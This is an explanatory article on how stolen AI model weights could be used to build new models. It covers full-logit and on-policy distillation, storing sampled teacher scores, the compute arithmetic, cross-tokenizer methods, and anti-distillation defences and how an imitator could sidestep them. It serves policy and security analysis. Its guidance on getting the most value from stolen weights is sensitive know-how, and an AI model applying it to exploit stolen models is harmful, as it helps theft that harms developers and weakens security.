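# Stolen Model Weights as a Base for Distillation, Fine-Tuning and Synthetic Data

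## What does a holder of the weights have that a paying user does not?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers set during training. The weights and the architecture, which determines how those numbers combine, make up the whole trained model. The weights fit in a file that can be copied. Most developers of the strongest language models keep that file on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface for sending prompts and receiving answers. Others release open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.

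Someone who steals unpublished weights can run the model, which is the obvious use and the baseline for judging any other. They can also use the weights to help build new models in four ways. They can train a model of their own design to match the stolen model's full output probabilities, which is a form of distillation. They can also train the stolen model further, have it write training data, or study it to learn how its developer made it. A rival who has stolen nothing can already do much of this with open-weight models or with answers bought through an API, which American developers accuse competitors of having harvested on a large scale between 2024 and 2026. How much a theft adds therefore depends on what the thief can do with the weights that a rival cannot do with these substitutes.

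### What is in the file, and how text comes out of it

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the weights of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, for example, take up 60.8 GiB, small enough for an ordinary laptop's disk. The model has 116.8 billion parameters (individual weights) in 36 layers. The file is this small because OpenAI compresses 114.7 billion of the parameters to 4.25 bits each, or about 61 billion bytes in total. The remaining 2.1 billion add about 4 billion bytes if they take the usual 16 bits, which brings the total to almost exactly the published size. The strongest unpublished models are much bigger, and the research organisation RAND put them in the terabytes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

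gpt-oss-120b is a mixture-of-experts model: its layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, the "experts", and each piece of text passes through only a few of them. Of its 116.8 billion parameters only 5.1 billion do any work on a given piece. These are its active parameters, and they largely determine what the model costs to run.

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words; RAND estimates about four tokens for every three words. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers and passes these lists through its layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms each list separately. Both steps consist mostly of multiplying the lists by tables of weights, and the intermediate results are called activations. The model applies one more table of weights, its head, after the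 last layer. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) defines the head as the final linear layer that produces the logits, which are scores for every token in the vocabulary. The models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so they produced 50,257 logits at each step.

The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

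p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If a vocabulary had three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A sampling program then picks one token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. Each run of the model is called a forward pass, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand forward passes.

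Sampling discards most of this information. A reader who sees the first token in the answer cannot tell whether its probability was 0.67 or 0.99, or which other tokens were nearly as likely.

### How training fills the file

The weights start out as random numbers. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of text. At each position, a program computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. A backward pass through the layers then computes the gradient, which is how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and the program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

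Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent. The developer trains it on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever earned a high score. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes post-training techniques as raising a model's capabilities significantly and usually at low cost. So "the weights" of a commercial model can mean several files. The developer's servers run the post-trained checkpoint, and a thief who copies it does not necessarily get the base model as well.

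According to RAND, thieves want the weights because they are the culmination of everything that is hard about training an advanced model: the computing power, the data, and the improvements in method. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models that are now well behind the frontier. Anyone who wants to reproduce the weights independently has to pay for all of that. Someone who has copied them needs the architecture, which they may be able to infer from the structure of the weights, and computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens.

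Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, was slightly more cautious about the architecture in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He said that one cannot always infer it fully from the weights and that a thief also needs some knowledge of machine learning, but he called these obstacles "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights oneself. His chief worry was that someone would use a stolen model to do something terrible, which requires only running it. RAND's argument about cost applies equally to a thief who wants to build models, but it does not show that the weights alone are enough to do so.

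### The API and the file compared

Providers differ in what they let customers see. OpenAI, for example, lets a customer request the log probabilities of at most 20 tokens at each position, according to *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its two main text interfaces. The limit was five in 2023, according to OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023). A log probability is the logit minus a constant that is the same for every token at that position, so the 20 values give the differences between the top candidates' logits. The customer gets no values for the tens of thousands of lower-ranked tokens.

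A paying user cannot always get even the 20 log probabilities. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported that some models in the GPT-5 series rejected the request, with a message saying that reasoning models do not support it. Other models returned a value for the chosen token only, or failed with a server error when the user asked for two or more candidates. One user got five candidates from GPT-5.1. These reports come from customers' own tests, and the results changed while the thread was running.

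A paying user has even less access to the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* states that the API does not show these tokens, although the customer pays for them. Customers can request a summary at one of several levels of detail, though JD42 complained on the same forum, in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, that one level had stopped returning anything. People who run an open-weight model themselves can see its raw reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to process it for gpt-oss, and mentions that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer it for now.

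| | Paying API user | Holder of the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | Yes, unless the provider refuses or filters it | Yes |
| Logits | At most 20 candidates per position at OpenAI, fewer or none for some models | The whole vocabulary at every position |
| Raw chain of thought | The provider hides or summarises it | All of it |
| Internal activations | No | Every layer, for every token |
| Gradients | No | Yes, for any loss the holder chooses |
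| Right to retrain | Only through a fine-tuning service, if the provider sells one; the provider keeps the new weights | No legal right for a thief, but nothing technical in the way |
| Volume | As much as budget and the provider's limits allow | As much as the holder's hardware allows |
| Price | A fee per token, hidden reasoning included | Hardware and electricity |
| Monitoring and filters | The provider can log, score and block requests | None by the developer |
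| Loss of access | The provider can close the account or retire the model | The copy keeps working, without updates |

Some rows of the table matter much more than others for building models. The two columns hardly differ on text, which makes up most training data. An OpenAI API customer can request up to 128 answers to a single prompt, and pays for the tokens in all of them. A rich customer can largely overcome the differences in volume and price, but cannot buy activations, gradients or retraining without conditions from a provider that does not sell them.

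The last two rows concern the provider's power to intervene. OpenAI asks companies that build on its API to attach a stable identifier for each of their own users, to help it find those who break its rules. It also withdraws models, and has announced that GPT-5, released in August 2025, will shut down on 11 December 2026. A project that needs the same teacher model for two years therefore cannot rely on an API. A provider cannot monitor or switch off a copy of the weights on someone else's machines.

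Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets nearly everything in the right-hand column for that model, within the terms of its licence. The advantage of stolen weights over open ones therefore depends on how much better the stolen model is.

### What the file does not contain

A weights file is the product of a development effort, and most of what went into that effort stays behind with the developer.

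The training data is the largest item missing from the weights file. RAND repeats a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded ten terabytes. Much of such material comes from public websites or commercial suppliers, so a rival can gather something similar, but the file does not include a record of how the developer selected, cleaned and mixed it. The training code is missing too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a custom training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines as an example of a large and complex asset. The file also lacks the reinforcement-learning environments, which are the tasks, simulated tools and automatic scorers that the developer used to train the model to reason and act. The checkpoint contains the behaviour that this training produced, but a thief cannot carry the same training further without the tasks and scorers.

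Records of failed experiments are less visible, and the experiments can cost more than the successful run. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model and said this excluded earlier research and trial experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare that figure with analysts' estimates of well over $500 million for the company's total hardware spending, though the two aren't equivalent because hardware serves many projects over several years. A thief who has only the last model and wants to build the next one will have to repeat some of the failed experiments.

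Stealing the weights does not give the thief the staff who remember those experiments. Their knowledge is part of what RAND calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems, which are held in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish sharply between stealing weights and stealing insights. They write that a weights file gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability", whereas an insight can improve every model the adversary builds afterwards, if it has the computing power, data and engineers to apply the insight. They qualify this distinction in a footnote, saying that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. All four ways of building on a stolen file also weaken the distinction, because each uses a finished model to replace some of the data or know-how that the thief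 did not get.

### What training and running cost

Two rules of thumb for counting FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a computer) help compare these uses. N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens.

Running a model: about 2 × N FLOP per token

Training a model: about 6 × N × D FLOP

Kaplan and colleagues set out both figures in 2020. In a forward pass, each active weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives the 2. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation because, as *CWM* (2025) explains in its derivation, it computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs to each layer. This adds 4, for a total of 6. Only active parameters count because each token's computation involves only the weights it passes through, as the appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced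 GPT-3, shows. For gpt-oss-120b, counting all the parameters would overstate the computation by a factor of about 23.

The rules leave out the part of the attention step that grows with the length of the text. By Kaplan and colleagues' formulas, in a model of standard shape, this part adds a fraction of the 2 × N equal to the text length divided by 12 times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that stands for each token). For a width of 10,000, a text of 8,000 tokens adds about 7 per cent, and one of 120,000 tokens doubles the compute. The rules therefore work well for ordinary pretraining but give estimates that are too low for agents that work through very long documents. They remain in general use. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with size, uses the same factors, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations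 for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include 6 × N × D as a formula that developers can use when they must estimate their training compute under the EU's AI Act.

Now take an invented model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. It corresponds to no real system, and the round numbers are there to keep the arithmetic easy. Its training takes

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

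The European Commission also gives a formula based on hardware. One example assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip runs at half its peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the invented model needs about 5 million chip-hours, or three weeks on 10,000 chips. That figure covers only the successful run, because the Commission's definition of training compute leaves out exploratory research and failed experiments. The definition also leaves out the training of a parent model used in distillation, so a distilled model can have a low official figure no matter how much compute its parent took to train.

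Running the invented model takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Generating a trillion tokens, a large training set, takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 2 per cent of what the model's training took. This takes more chip-hours than the FLOP count suggests, because chips that generate text one token at a time spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. At RAND's ceiling of half a cent per thousand tokens, a 2024 figure for other models, the trillion tokens would cost $5 million.

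The 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP that a thief avoids is worth less each year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that pace held, a competent rival could match the hypothetical model two years later with an eighth of the computing, roughly 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Luisa Rodriguez raised a similar objection in the Rodriguez and Harris interview, asking Nevo whether the next generation of models would soon make the stolen one obsolete. He replied that this depends on what the thief wants it for, and that in a race between countries a stolen model might still give years of advantage.

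## How does distillation from full logits work, and what does it add to learning from text?

In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. Distillation has two main forms. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained students to match a teacher's output probabilities in 2015, and Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush trained them on text the teacher had written in 2016. In *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider matching probabilities the harder form to defend against.

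Anyone who can buy a model's answers can distil from text, but distilling from full logits in practice requires the weights, so if logits taught a student far more than text does, that alone would make stolen weights valuable to a model builder. The mathematics suggests that the advantage of logits is smaller than the amount of extra data would imply, and the experimental results are mostly consistent with this. The larger advantage comes from having the teacher score text that the student wrote.

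### The training objective

The teacher and the student read the same text, and each produces its own logits at every position. Distillation often converts these to probabilities with a softmax that includes a temperature, τ:

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

At a temperature of 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and higher temperatures flatten the distribution. For example, suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, A, B, C and D, to which the teacher gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. A temperature of 2 changes these to 0.44, 0.31, 0.16 and 0.08, which gives the student a stronger signal about the less likely tokens.

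Published recipes differ on whether the student's logits get the same temperature as the teacher's. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) applies it to both models, so a student that matches the teacher at a temperature of 2 also matches it at 1. *Let the Data Decide* (2026), which covers distillation during continued pretraining, applies it only to the teacher, so a perfectly trained student reproduces the flattened distribution at a temperature of 1.

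The training program next measures how far the student's probabilities p are from the teacher's probabilities t. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(t‖p) = Σ_i t_i ln(t_i / p_i)

Suppose an untrained student gives each of the four tokens a probability of 0.25. At temperature 1, the four terms are 0.525, 0.055, −0.091 and −0.051, and the divergence is about 0.44 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The divergence is zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Google's *Gemma 2* (2024) instead minimises −Σ t_i ln p_i. This is larger than the divergence by the teacher's entropy, 0.95 nats here, which doesn't depend on the student, so minimising either quantity trains the student in the same way.

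Swapping the two distributions gives the reverse divergence, KL(p‖t), which is 0.65 nats in the example. The two divergences penalize different mistakes. If the teacher gives a token 0.30 and the student gives it only 0.001, that token adds 1.71 nats to the forward divergence and almost nothing to the reverse. If the student gives 0.30 to a token that the teacher puts at 0.001, the 1.71 nats go to the reverse divergence instead. Minimizing the forward divergence therefore pushes a student to cover everything the teacher might write, even if a small student has to spread its probability thinly. Minimizing the reverse pushes it to avoid whatever the teacher would not write, even if that means dropping some of the teacher's alternatives.

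Researchers disagree about which direction works better. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models at Samsung with each. The forward divergence produced a loss of 2.75, while the reverse produced 3.37, which was worse than the 2.81 of a student with no teacher. This loss, the standard one in pretraining, was likely to favour the forward divergence because it is a forward measure. Fang and colleagues found little difference when fine-tuning on grade-school maths problems. Their largest student scored 73.1 per cent with the forward divergence and 73.9 per cent with the reverse.

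To train the student, the program needs the gradient of the divergence with respect to each of the student's logits. For the forward divergence at temperature 1, Anshumann and colleagues derive it in an appendix, and it is very simple:

∂L/∂z_i = p_i − t_i

The gradient for each logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. In the example, the gradients are −0.35 for A, −0.05 for B, +0.17 for C and +0.23 for D. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so A rises a lot, B rises a little, and C and D fall.

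### One sampled token compared with the whole distribution

A student that learns from text uses the same formula with less informative targets. The token the teacher wrote gets probability 1, and every other token gets 0. If the teacher wrote A, the gradient for A is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, and for each of the others it is 0.25. The table shows all four possibilities and the probability of each.

| Token | Full logits | Teacher writes A (60%) | Teacher writes B (30%) | Teacher writes C (8%) | Teacher writes D (2%) | Weighted average of the four |
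| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −0.35 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| B | −0.05 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| D | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.23 |

For A, the average gradient is 0.60 × (−0.75) + 0.40 × 0.25 = −0.35, the same as the full-logit gradient. This holds for any vocabulary because the teacher writes token i with probability t_i, so the ones and zeros average to t_i.

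At a given prefix (the text so far) and at temperature 1, full logits push the student in the same direction as sampled text does on average, but without the sampling noise, which can be considerable. The student should raise B slightly, but 70 per cent of samples push it down. The standard deviation of the sampled gradient for B is 0.46, nine times the size of the gradient itself, and the student would need more than 80 samples at that same prefix to reduce the noise to the size of the gradient. A buyer of text rarely gets that many. Even the 128 answers that OpenAI will return to one prompt soon diverge, so most later prefixes occur only once.

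However, training tolerates noise well, because it averages gradients over many thousands of positions before each weight update, and most of what a model learns from one prefix also applies to similar ones. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a study by an AI company that offers a model-training service, likewise notes that whole answers sampled from the teacher give an unbiased estimate of its distribution and lead to the same objective as training on the full distribution.

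The first condition for this equivalence is that the text comes from the teacher's distribution at temperature 1. People often sample at a lower temperature and exclude unlikely tokens to keep odd choices out of the answer. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes testing the models' reasoning at a temperature of 0.6 and sampling from only the 20 most likely tokens. In the four-token example, that temperature alone raises A from 0.60 to 0.74 and cuts D from 0.02 to 0.003. A student trained on such text learns a narrower distribution than the teacher's, which may suit someone who only wants good answers. However, a holder of the weights can choose the temperature, and a customer may not be able to.

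*Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching* (2025) argues that the usual objective, the KL divergence, also hardly uses some of the information in the logits. If the teacher gives one token a probability of one in a million and another one in a billion, their logits differ by 6.9, yet the gradients p_i − t_i for the two are practically identical. The paper proposes a loss that works on the logits directly, which would let the student learn differences that sampled text could convey only after a huge number of samples. Other attempts to replace the KL divergence have gone badly, though. When Anshumann and colleagues trained on the mean squared error, the loss was 5.38, against 2.75 for the forward KL divergence.

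### Storing or recomputing the scores

Full logits are so large that they are awkward to store. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and 2 bytes per score, each position takes 300,000 bytes, so the logits for a trillion tokens of training text take 300 petabytes, compared with a few terabytes for the text itself. Anshumann and colleagues put the figure for Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, at 128 petabytes, which works out at one byte per score.

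Someone who has the weights can run the teacher during the student's training instead of storing its logits, but this takes a lot of computing power. The hypothetical model from the previous section, with 100 billion active parameters, needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to score a token. Training a student with 10 billion active parameters on that token takes 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, so the teacher would account for more than three-quarters of the computation. Scoring existing text is still faster than generating new text, because the chips can process all the positions at once.

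A developer who wants to train several students can save money by running the teacher once and keeping some of its scores. Keeping only the K most likely tokens at each position, as *Let the Data Decide* does, can distort what the student learns. Suppose the developer keeps only A and B in the four-token example. Anshumann and colleagues prove that, without a correction, the student does best by scaling up the kept probabilities until they sum to 1, giving 0.67 for A and 0.33 for B. The student becomes overconfident about the common tokens and learns that C and D never occur.

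Their alternative is to draw 50 tokens at random from the teacher's distribution at each position and store how often each one came up. Likely tokens come up repeatedly, so the draws yield only about 12 different tokens on average. By the argument above about sampled text, the resulting gradient equals the full-logit gradient on average, and 50 draws remove most of the noise. When the team measured both gradients for a whole batch of text, the directions differed by only 4 degrees. Keeping the 12 most likely tokens instead gave a gradient 58 degrees off, and keeping the top 300 still left it 30 degrees off.

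The team then pretrained 300-million-parameter students on 10 billion tokens of web text, using a 3-billion-parameter teacher. Lower losses are better.

| What the student learned from, at each position | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| The web text alone | 2.81 |
| The teacher's 12 most likely tokens | 2.87 |
| The teacher's 25 most likely tokens | 2.82 |
| The teacher's 300 most likely tokens | 2.76 |
| The 20 most likely, with the leftover probability given to the token that actually came next | 2.76 |
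| About 2 different tokens drawn at random from the teacher | 2.77 |
| About 12 different tokens drawn at random | 2.75 |
| The teacher's whole distribution | 2.75 |

The team used three bytes for each stored token, so 12 tokens per position take up 36 terabytes per trillion tokens of training text. That is less than one 8,000th of 300 petabytes, and the student did as well. Training with stored scores was also 1.7 to 2.6 times faster than running the teacher alongside the student. But the scores are valid only for the exact text that preceded them. When the team shuffled the documents differently for the two models, the prefixes no longer matched, and the stored scores gave 90 per cent of the benefit of a live teacher, compared with 96 per cent with matching prefixes.

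Google has used a similar method at a much larger scale. It pretrained every model in its open-weight Gemma 3 family by distillation, the largest on 14 trillion tokens, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The vocabulary has 262,000 entries, so storing the teacher's full scores for 14 trillion tokens would have taken about 7 exabytes at 2 bytes per score. Google instead sampled 256 tokens per position, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, then set all other tokens' probabilities to zero and rescaled those of the sampled ones to add up to 1. This makes each sampled token's target slightly too high, but the dropped tokens usually have little total probability.

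### How much better do students get?

Over the 10 billion tokens, training on the whole distribution lowered the Samsung students' loss by 0.06 nats, so they gave the correct next token about 6 per cent more probability on average. Their mean score on a set of standard language tests rose from 40.4 to 42.1. With ten times as much training text, the loss was 2.48 with either method, although distillation still raised the test score from 45.0 to 46.2. Distillation therefore seems to have helped these students learn faster more than it raised the level they could eventually reach. A bigger student kept more of the benefit. It had 3 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens with Llama 3 8B as its teacher. Distillation lowered its loss from 2.37 to 2.34 and raised its test score from 55.6 to 57.5. The gap in test scores was wider after instruction tuning, with 54.5 for the student trained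 only on text and 58.4 for the distilled one.

Fang and colleagues fine-tuned students of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on the worked answers in three sets of exercises, with and without the probabilities from a teacher of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Standard logit distillation improved accuracy in 11 of the 13 cases, by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points. In the other two, both with Llama students on grade-school maths, accuracy fell by 0.6 and 1.4 points.

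Both experiments compare a student that has a teacher with one that has none. A rival choosing between an API and a weights file has a teacher either way, because the API provides the teacher's text. The Samsung results with randomly drawn tokens come closest to testing that choice, since each draw is what one more sample of the teacher's text would have supplied at that position. With about two different tokens per position, the student closed two-thirds of the gap between training on web text alone and training on the whole distribution. With five, it closed the whole gap to two decimal places, and the remaining hundred thousand or so scores added nothing measurable. These were small models, and a gap might appear at larger sizes, but the result fits the mathematics, which implies that full logits replace a handful of extra samples.

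Even a provider's limited log probabilities could supply much of this. Keeping 20 scores, OpenAI's maximum, and correcting for the leftover probability closed 73 per cent of the gap. However, the Samsung teacher was scoring existing web text, whereas OpenAI's chat interface gives log probabilities for the answers its own models write.

Access to the weights also let the Samsung team train the teacher before distilling from it. When they trained a student on web text, using an unmodified Llama 3 8B as the teacher barely helped, lowering the student's loss from 2.99 to 2.98. After they trained the teacher on 50 billion tokens of the same kind of text, the student's loss fell to 2.96 and its test score was one point higher than without a teacher. An API customer cannot prepare a teacher this way unless the provider sells that kind of training. Training the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter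 model on 50 billion tokens would take 3 × 10²² FLOP, about a third of one per cent of the compute used for its original training.

### Scoring the student's own writing

A student trained only on text its teacher wrote learns to continue from the teacher's words, whether or not the training includes the teacher's logits for that text. When it later writes an answer by itself, it has to continue from its own words, including mistakes that the teacher would never have made. Suppose it has a one in a thousand chance of making such a mistake at each token. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, it has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one, and from then on it is continuing from text that its training data did not cover. Thinking Machines Lab calls this compounding error and compares the student to a chess novice who watches a grandmaster play, and so sees excellent moves in positions that novices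 seldom reach.

In on-policy distillation, which Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues studied for language models in 2023, the student is trained on its own answers to prompts. The teacher processes each answer in a single forward pass and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. The training program rewards the student for each token by ln t − ln p, the teacher's log probability minus the student's, and adjusts the student's weights to make tokens with higher rewards more likely. In the four-token example, the student gets a penalty of 2.53 for picking D and a reward of 0.88 for picking A. The average over all four tokens is a penalty of 0.65, which is the reverse KL divergence.

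Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. A small Qwen model solved it as plain arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The larger teacher model put the heaviest penalties on the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. It did not penalise the final answer, which was wrong but predictable from the text before it. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have given the whole attempt a single score, without showing where it went wrong.

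This method needs a teacher that can give the probability of each token in any text it receives. A chat API that returns only new answers, even with their log probabilities, does not show how likely the model would have been to write someone else's sentence. A customer can ask the model to assess the student's work, but the reply is a written opinion without a probability for each token. Anyone who holds a model's weights, whether stolen or openly released, can compute these probabilities directly.

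Alibaba used on-policy distillation to make the smaller Qwen3 models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the largest models went through four stages of post-training, including two of reinforcement learning. Six smaller models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, learned from the largest ones instead. They first trained on text that these teachers had written, with and without visible reasoning. They then wrote their own answers, and training aligned their logits with those of a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters. This took a tenth of the GPU hours of the four-stage process.

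Thinking Machines Lab reproduces the figures from Alibaba's direct comparison of the two methods. AIME'24 is a set of 30 competition maths problems, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of hard science questions.

| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text distillation only | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

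The GPU hours don't include training the teacher, which had to go through the expensive process first. Alibaba paid for that training, but a thief would get the teacher without doing so, so the last row is close to what the thief would spend.

Thinking Machines Lab's own experiment comes closer to a comparison with text. It first trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 400,000 prompts with answers written by another Qwen model, which brought it to 60 per cent on AIME'24. The company estimated from the trend that reaching 70 per cent with more text would take about 2 million prompts. On-policy distillation reached 70 per cent with about 77,000 prompts. It used a ninth of the FLOP needed for the extra text if that text already existed, and about a thirtieth if the teacher still had to write it.

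The 2 million figure is an extrapolation, and nothing suggests that 70 per cent is the limit for text distillation. Thinking Machines Lab mentions a model of the same size that reached 86 per cent after DeepSeek trained it on text from its R1 model, using an undisclosed number of prompts. On-policy distillation therefore seems to save a lot of compute, but it is less clear that it improves how well a student can eventually perform.

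The company also used only one number per position, the teacher's log probability for the token the student had written. So the saving it measured came from scoring the student's own writing, not from full logits. Alibaba's recipe aligned the whole set of logits but also changed who wrote the text, so its results don't isolate the effect of full logits.

On-policy distillation can also make up for not having the tasks and automatic scorers the developer used for reinforcement learning, which a weights file does not include. Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter base model on maths by reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched the teacher in fewer than 10 training steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and the company estimated that distillation took 50 to 100 times less computation overall. In another test,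 the student came close to the teacher's maths score after training on 5,120 attempts at a single prompt. The company suggests that most of the effort in reinforcement learning goes into searching for strategies that work, and that a student can skip this search by copying the finished strategy. Someone with a stolen model could skip it too, and would not need many of the original tasks. But a student that starts from the teacher's own base model is about the easiest case for distillation.

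*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, an ICML 2026 paper, identifies two conditions for on-policy distillation to succeed. The student and teacher must have compatible "thinking patterns", and the teacher must be able to do things that the student has not already met in training. A stolen frontier model would easily meet the second condition for most students. The first is less certain when the student's design or history differs from the teacher's, which the next section discusses. Reverse divergence also can't help with a token that the student never tries, so Thinking Machines Lab and Alibaba both began by training the student on teacher-written text.

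*On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of a paper by Fu, Huang and colleagues, reports that scoring one token at a time is also brittle on long tasks. Fuller scores may therefore still help in training agents. The method has spread anyway, and Fu and colleagues list the developers of MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5, two other Chinese models, among its users. It also doesn't need much hardware. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes a run on a single machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips, in which a model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, learned to reason more briefly without losing accuracy.

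### Making logits less useful to a student

A provider can protect its logits by not returning them. Fang and colleagues looked for a way to return logits that are accurate enough for customers but bad for training. Their method multiplies the teacher's logits by a matrix before returning them. They trained the matrix to keep the correct next token ranked first and to turn the gradient that a simulated student would get from the logits away from its original direction. By the end of training, the new gradient was about 100 degrees from the original.

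On a set of harder maths problems, the matrix reduced the teacher's own accuracy from 53.8 to 50.4 per cent. A 3-billion-parameter student scored 44.0 per cent when it learned from the altered logits, compared with 50.8 from the original logits and 49.4 without a teacher. An imitator who noticed this could ignore the logits and lose only 1.4 points compared with using the originals. The defence can therefore remove the benefit of the logits, which was small in these experiments, but it can do further damage only if the imitator doesn't check whether the altered logits help.

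Defences that act on text have done worse. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine such defences, including paraphrasing the teacher's answers, cutting them short and planting errors in up to 30 per cent of them. The student had 7 billion parameters and the teacher 14 billion. Across three benchmarks, only one of the 27 results showed a substantial effect. Returning the final answer without the reasoning cut the student's maths score from 67.8 to 31.4 per cent, though it did not harm its coding. That difference is far bigger than any made by full logits in the experiments above, which suggests that a thief gains more from seeing the teacher's hidden reasoning than from seeing its probabilities.

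Most of these defences would not affect a thief, because a copy of the weights does not include them. Fang and colleagues apply their matrix after the model, which they leave unchanged, and Jiang's defences alter an answer once the model has written it. One exception is DOGe, a 2025 method that Fang and colleagues describe. It retrains the teacher's last layer to make the model's output harder to imitate, so a stolen copy would contain the altered layer. But Fang and colleagues class DOGe as a defence against text distillation, so its effect on a student that learns from full logits is uncertain.

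## Can a model of a different design learn from a stolen one, and how close can it come?

A thief who can run a stolen model may still want a model of their own design. Weights that take up a terabyte need at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them, and the thief may have fewer chips or chips of a different make. Running costs are another reason. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that they typically come to much more over a model's life than pretraining did. An unpublished architecture also needs its own software, whereas free programs already run the common open-weight designs. And a company can hardly publish or sell a model that is visibly someone else's.

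The thief can convert the stolen model by replacing some of its parts and retraining it briefly, or can train a new student from random weights with the stolen model as its teacher. Conversion takes hundreds of times less compute but keeps most of the original weights. A new student can have any size and layout, and in the example below, training it takes about a fifth of the compute used to train the teacher.

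### When the tokenizers differ

Text distillation works with any pair of tokenizers, because the student's tokenizer can re-split the teacher's text. Matching probabilities is harder when the tokenizers differ. Suppose the teacher's tokenizer splits "unlock" into "un" and "lock", while the student's splits it into "unl" and "ock". The teacher assigns a probability to every token that could follow "un", but the student makes no prediction at that point in the word, and its vocabulary has different entries. Because the two lists of probabilities don't match entry for entry, the training program can't subtract one from the other.

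The tokenizers do agree on where the word begins and ends. Approximate likelihood matching, the method of *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025), compares the two models over such shared stretches of text. Say the teacher gives "un" a probability of 0.5 and then "lock" 0.8, which makes 0.40 for the word. The student gives "unl" 0.25 and then "ock" 0.4, which makes 0.10. A full comparison would also need the probability of every other string that could have stood there, and there are infinitely many. The method therefore lumps them together as "anything else", with 0.60 for the teacher and 0.90 for the student. With the KL divergence as the measure, the loss is

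0.40 × ln(0.40 / 0.10) + 0.60 × ln(0.60 / 0.90) = 0.31 nats

and it falls to zero only when the student also gives the word 0.40.

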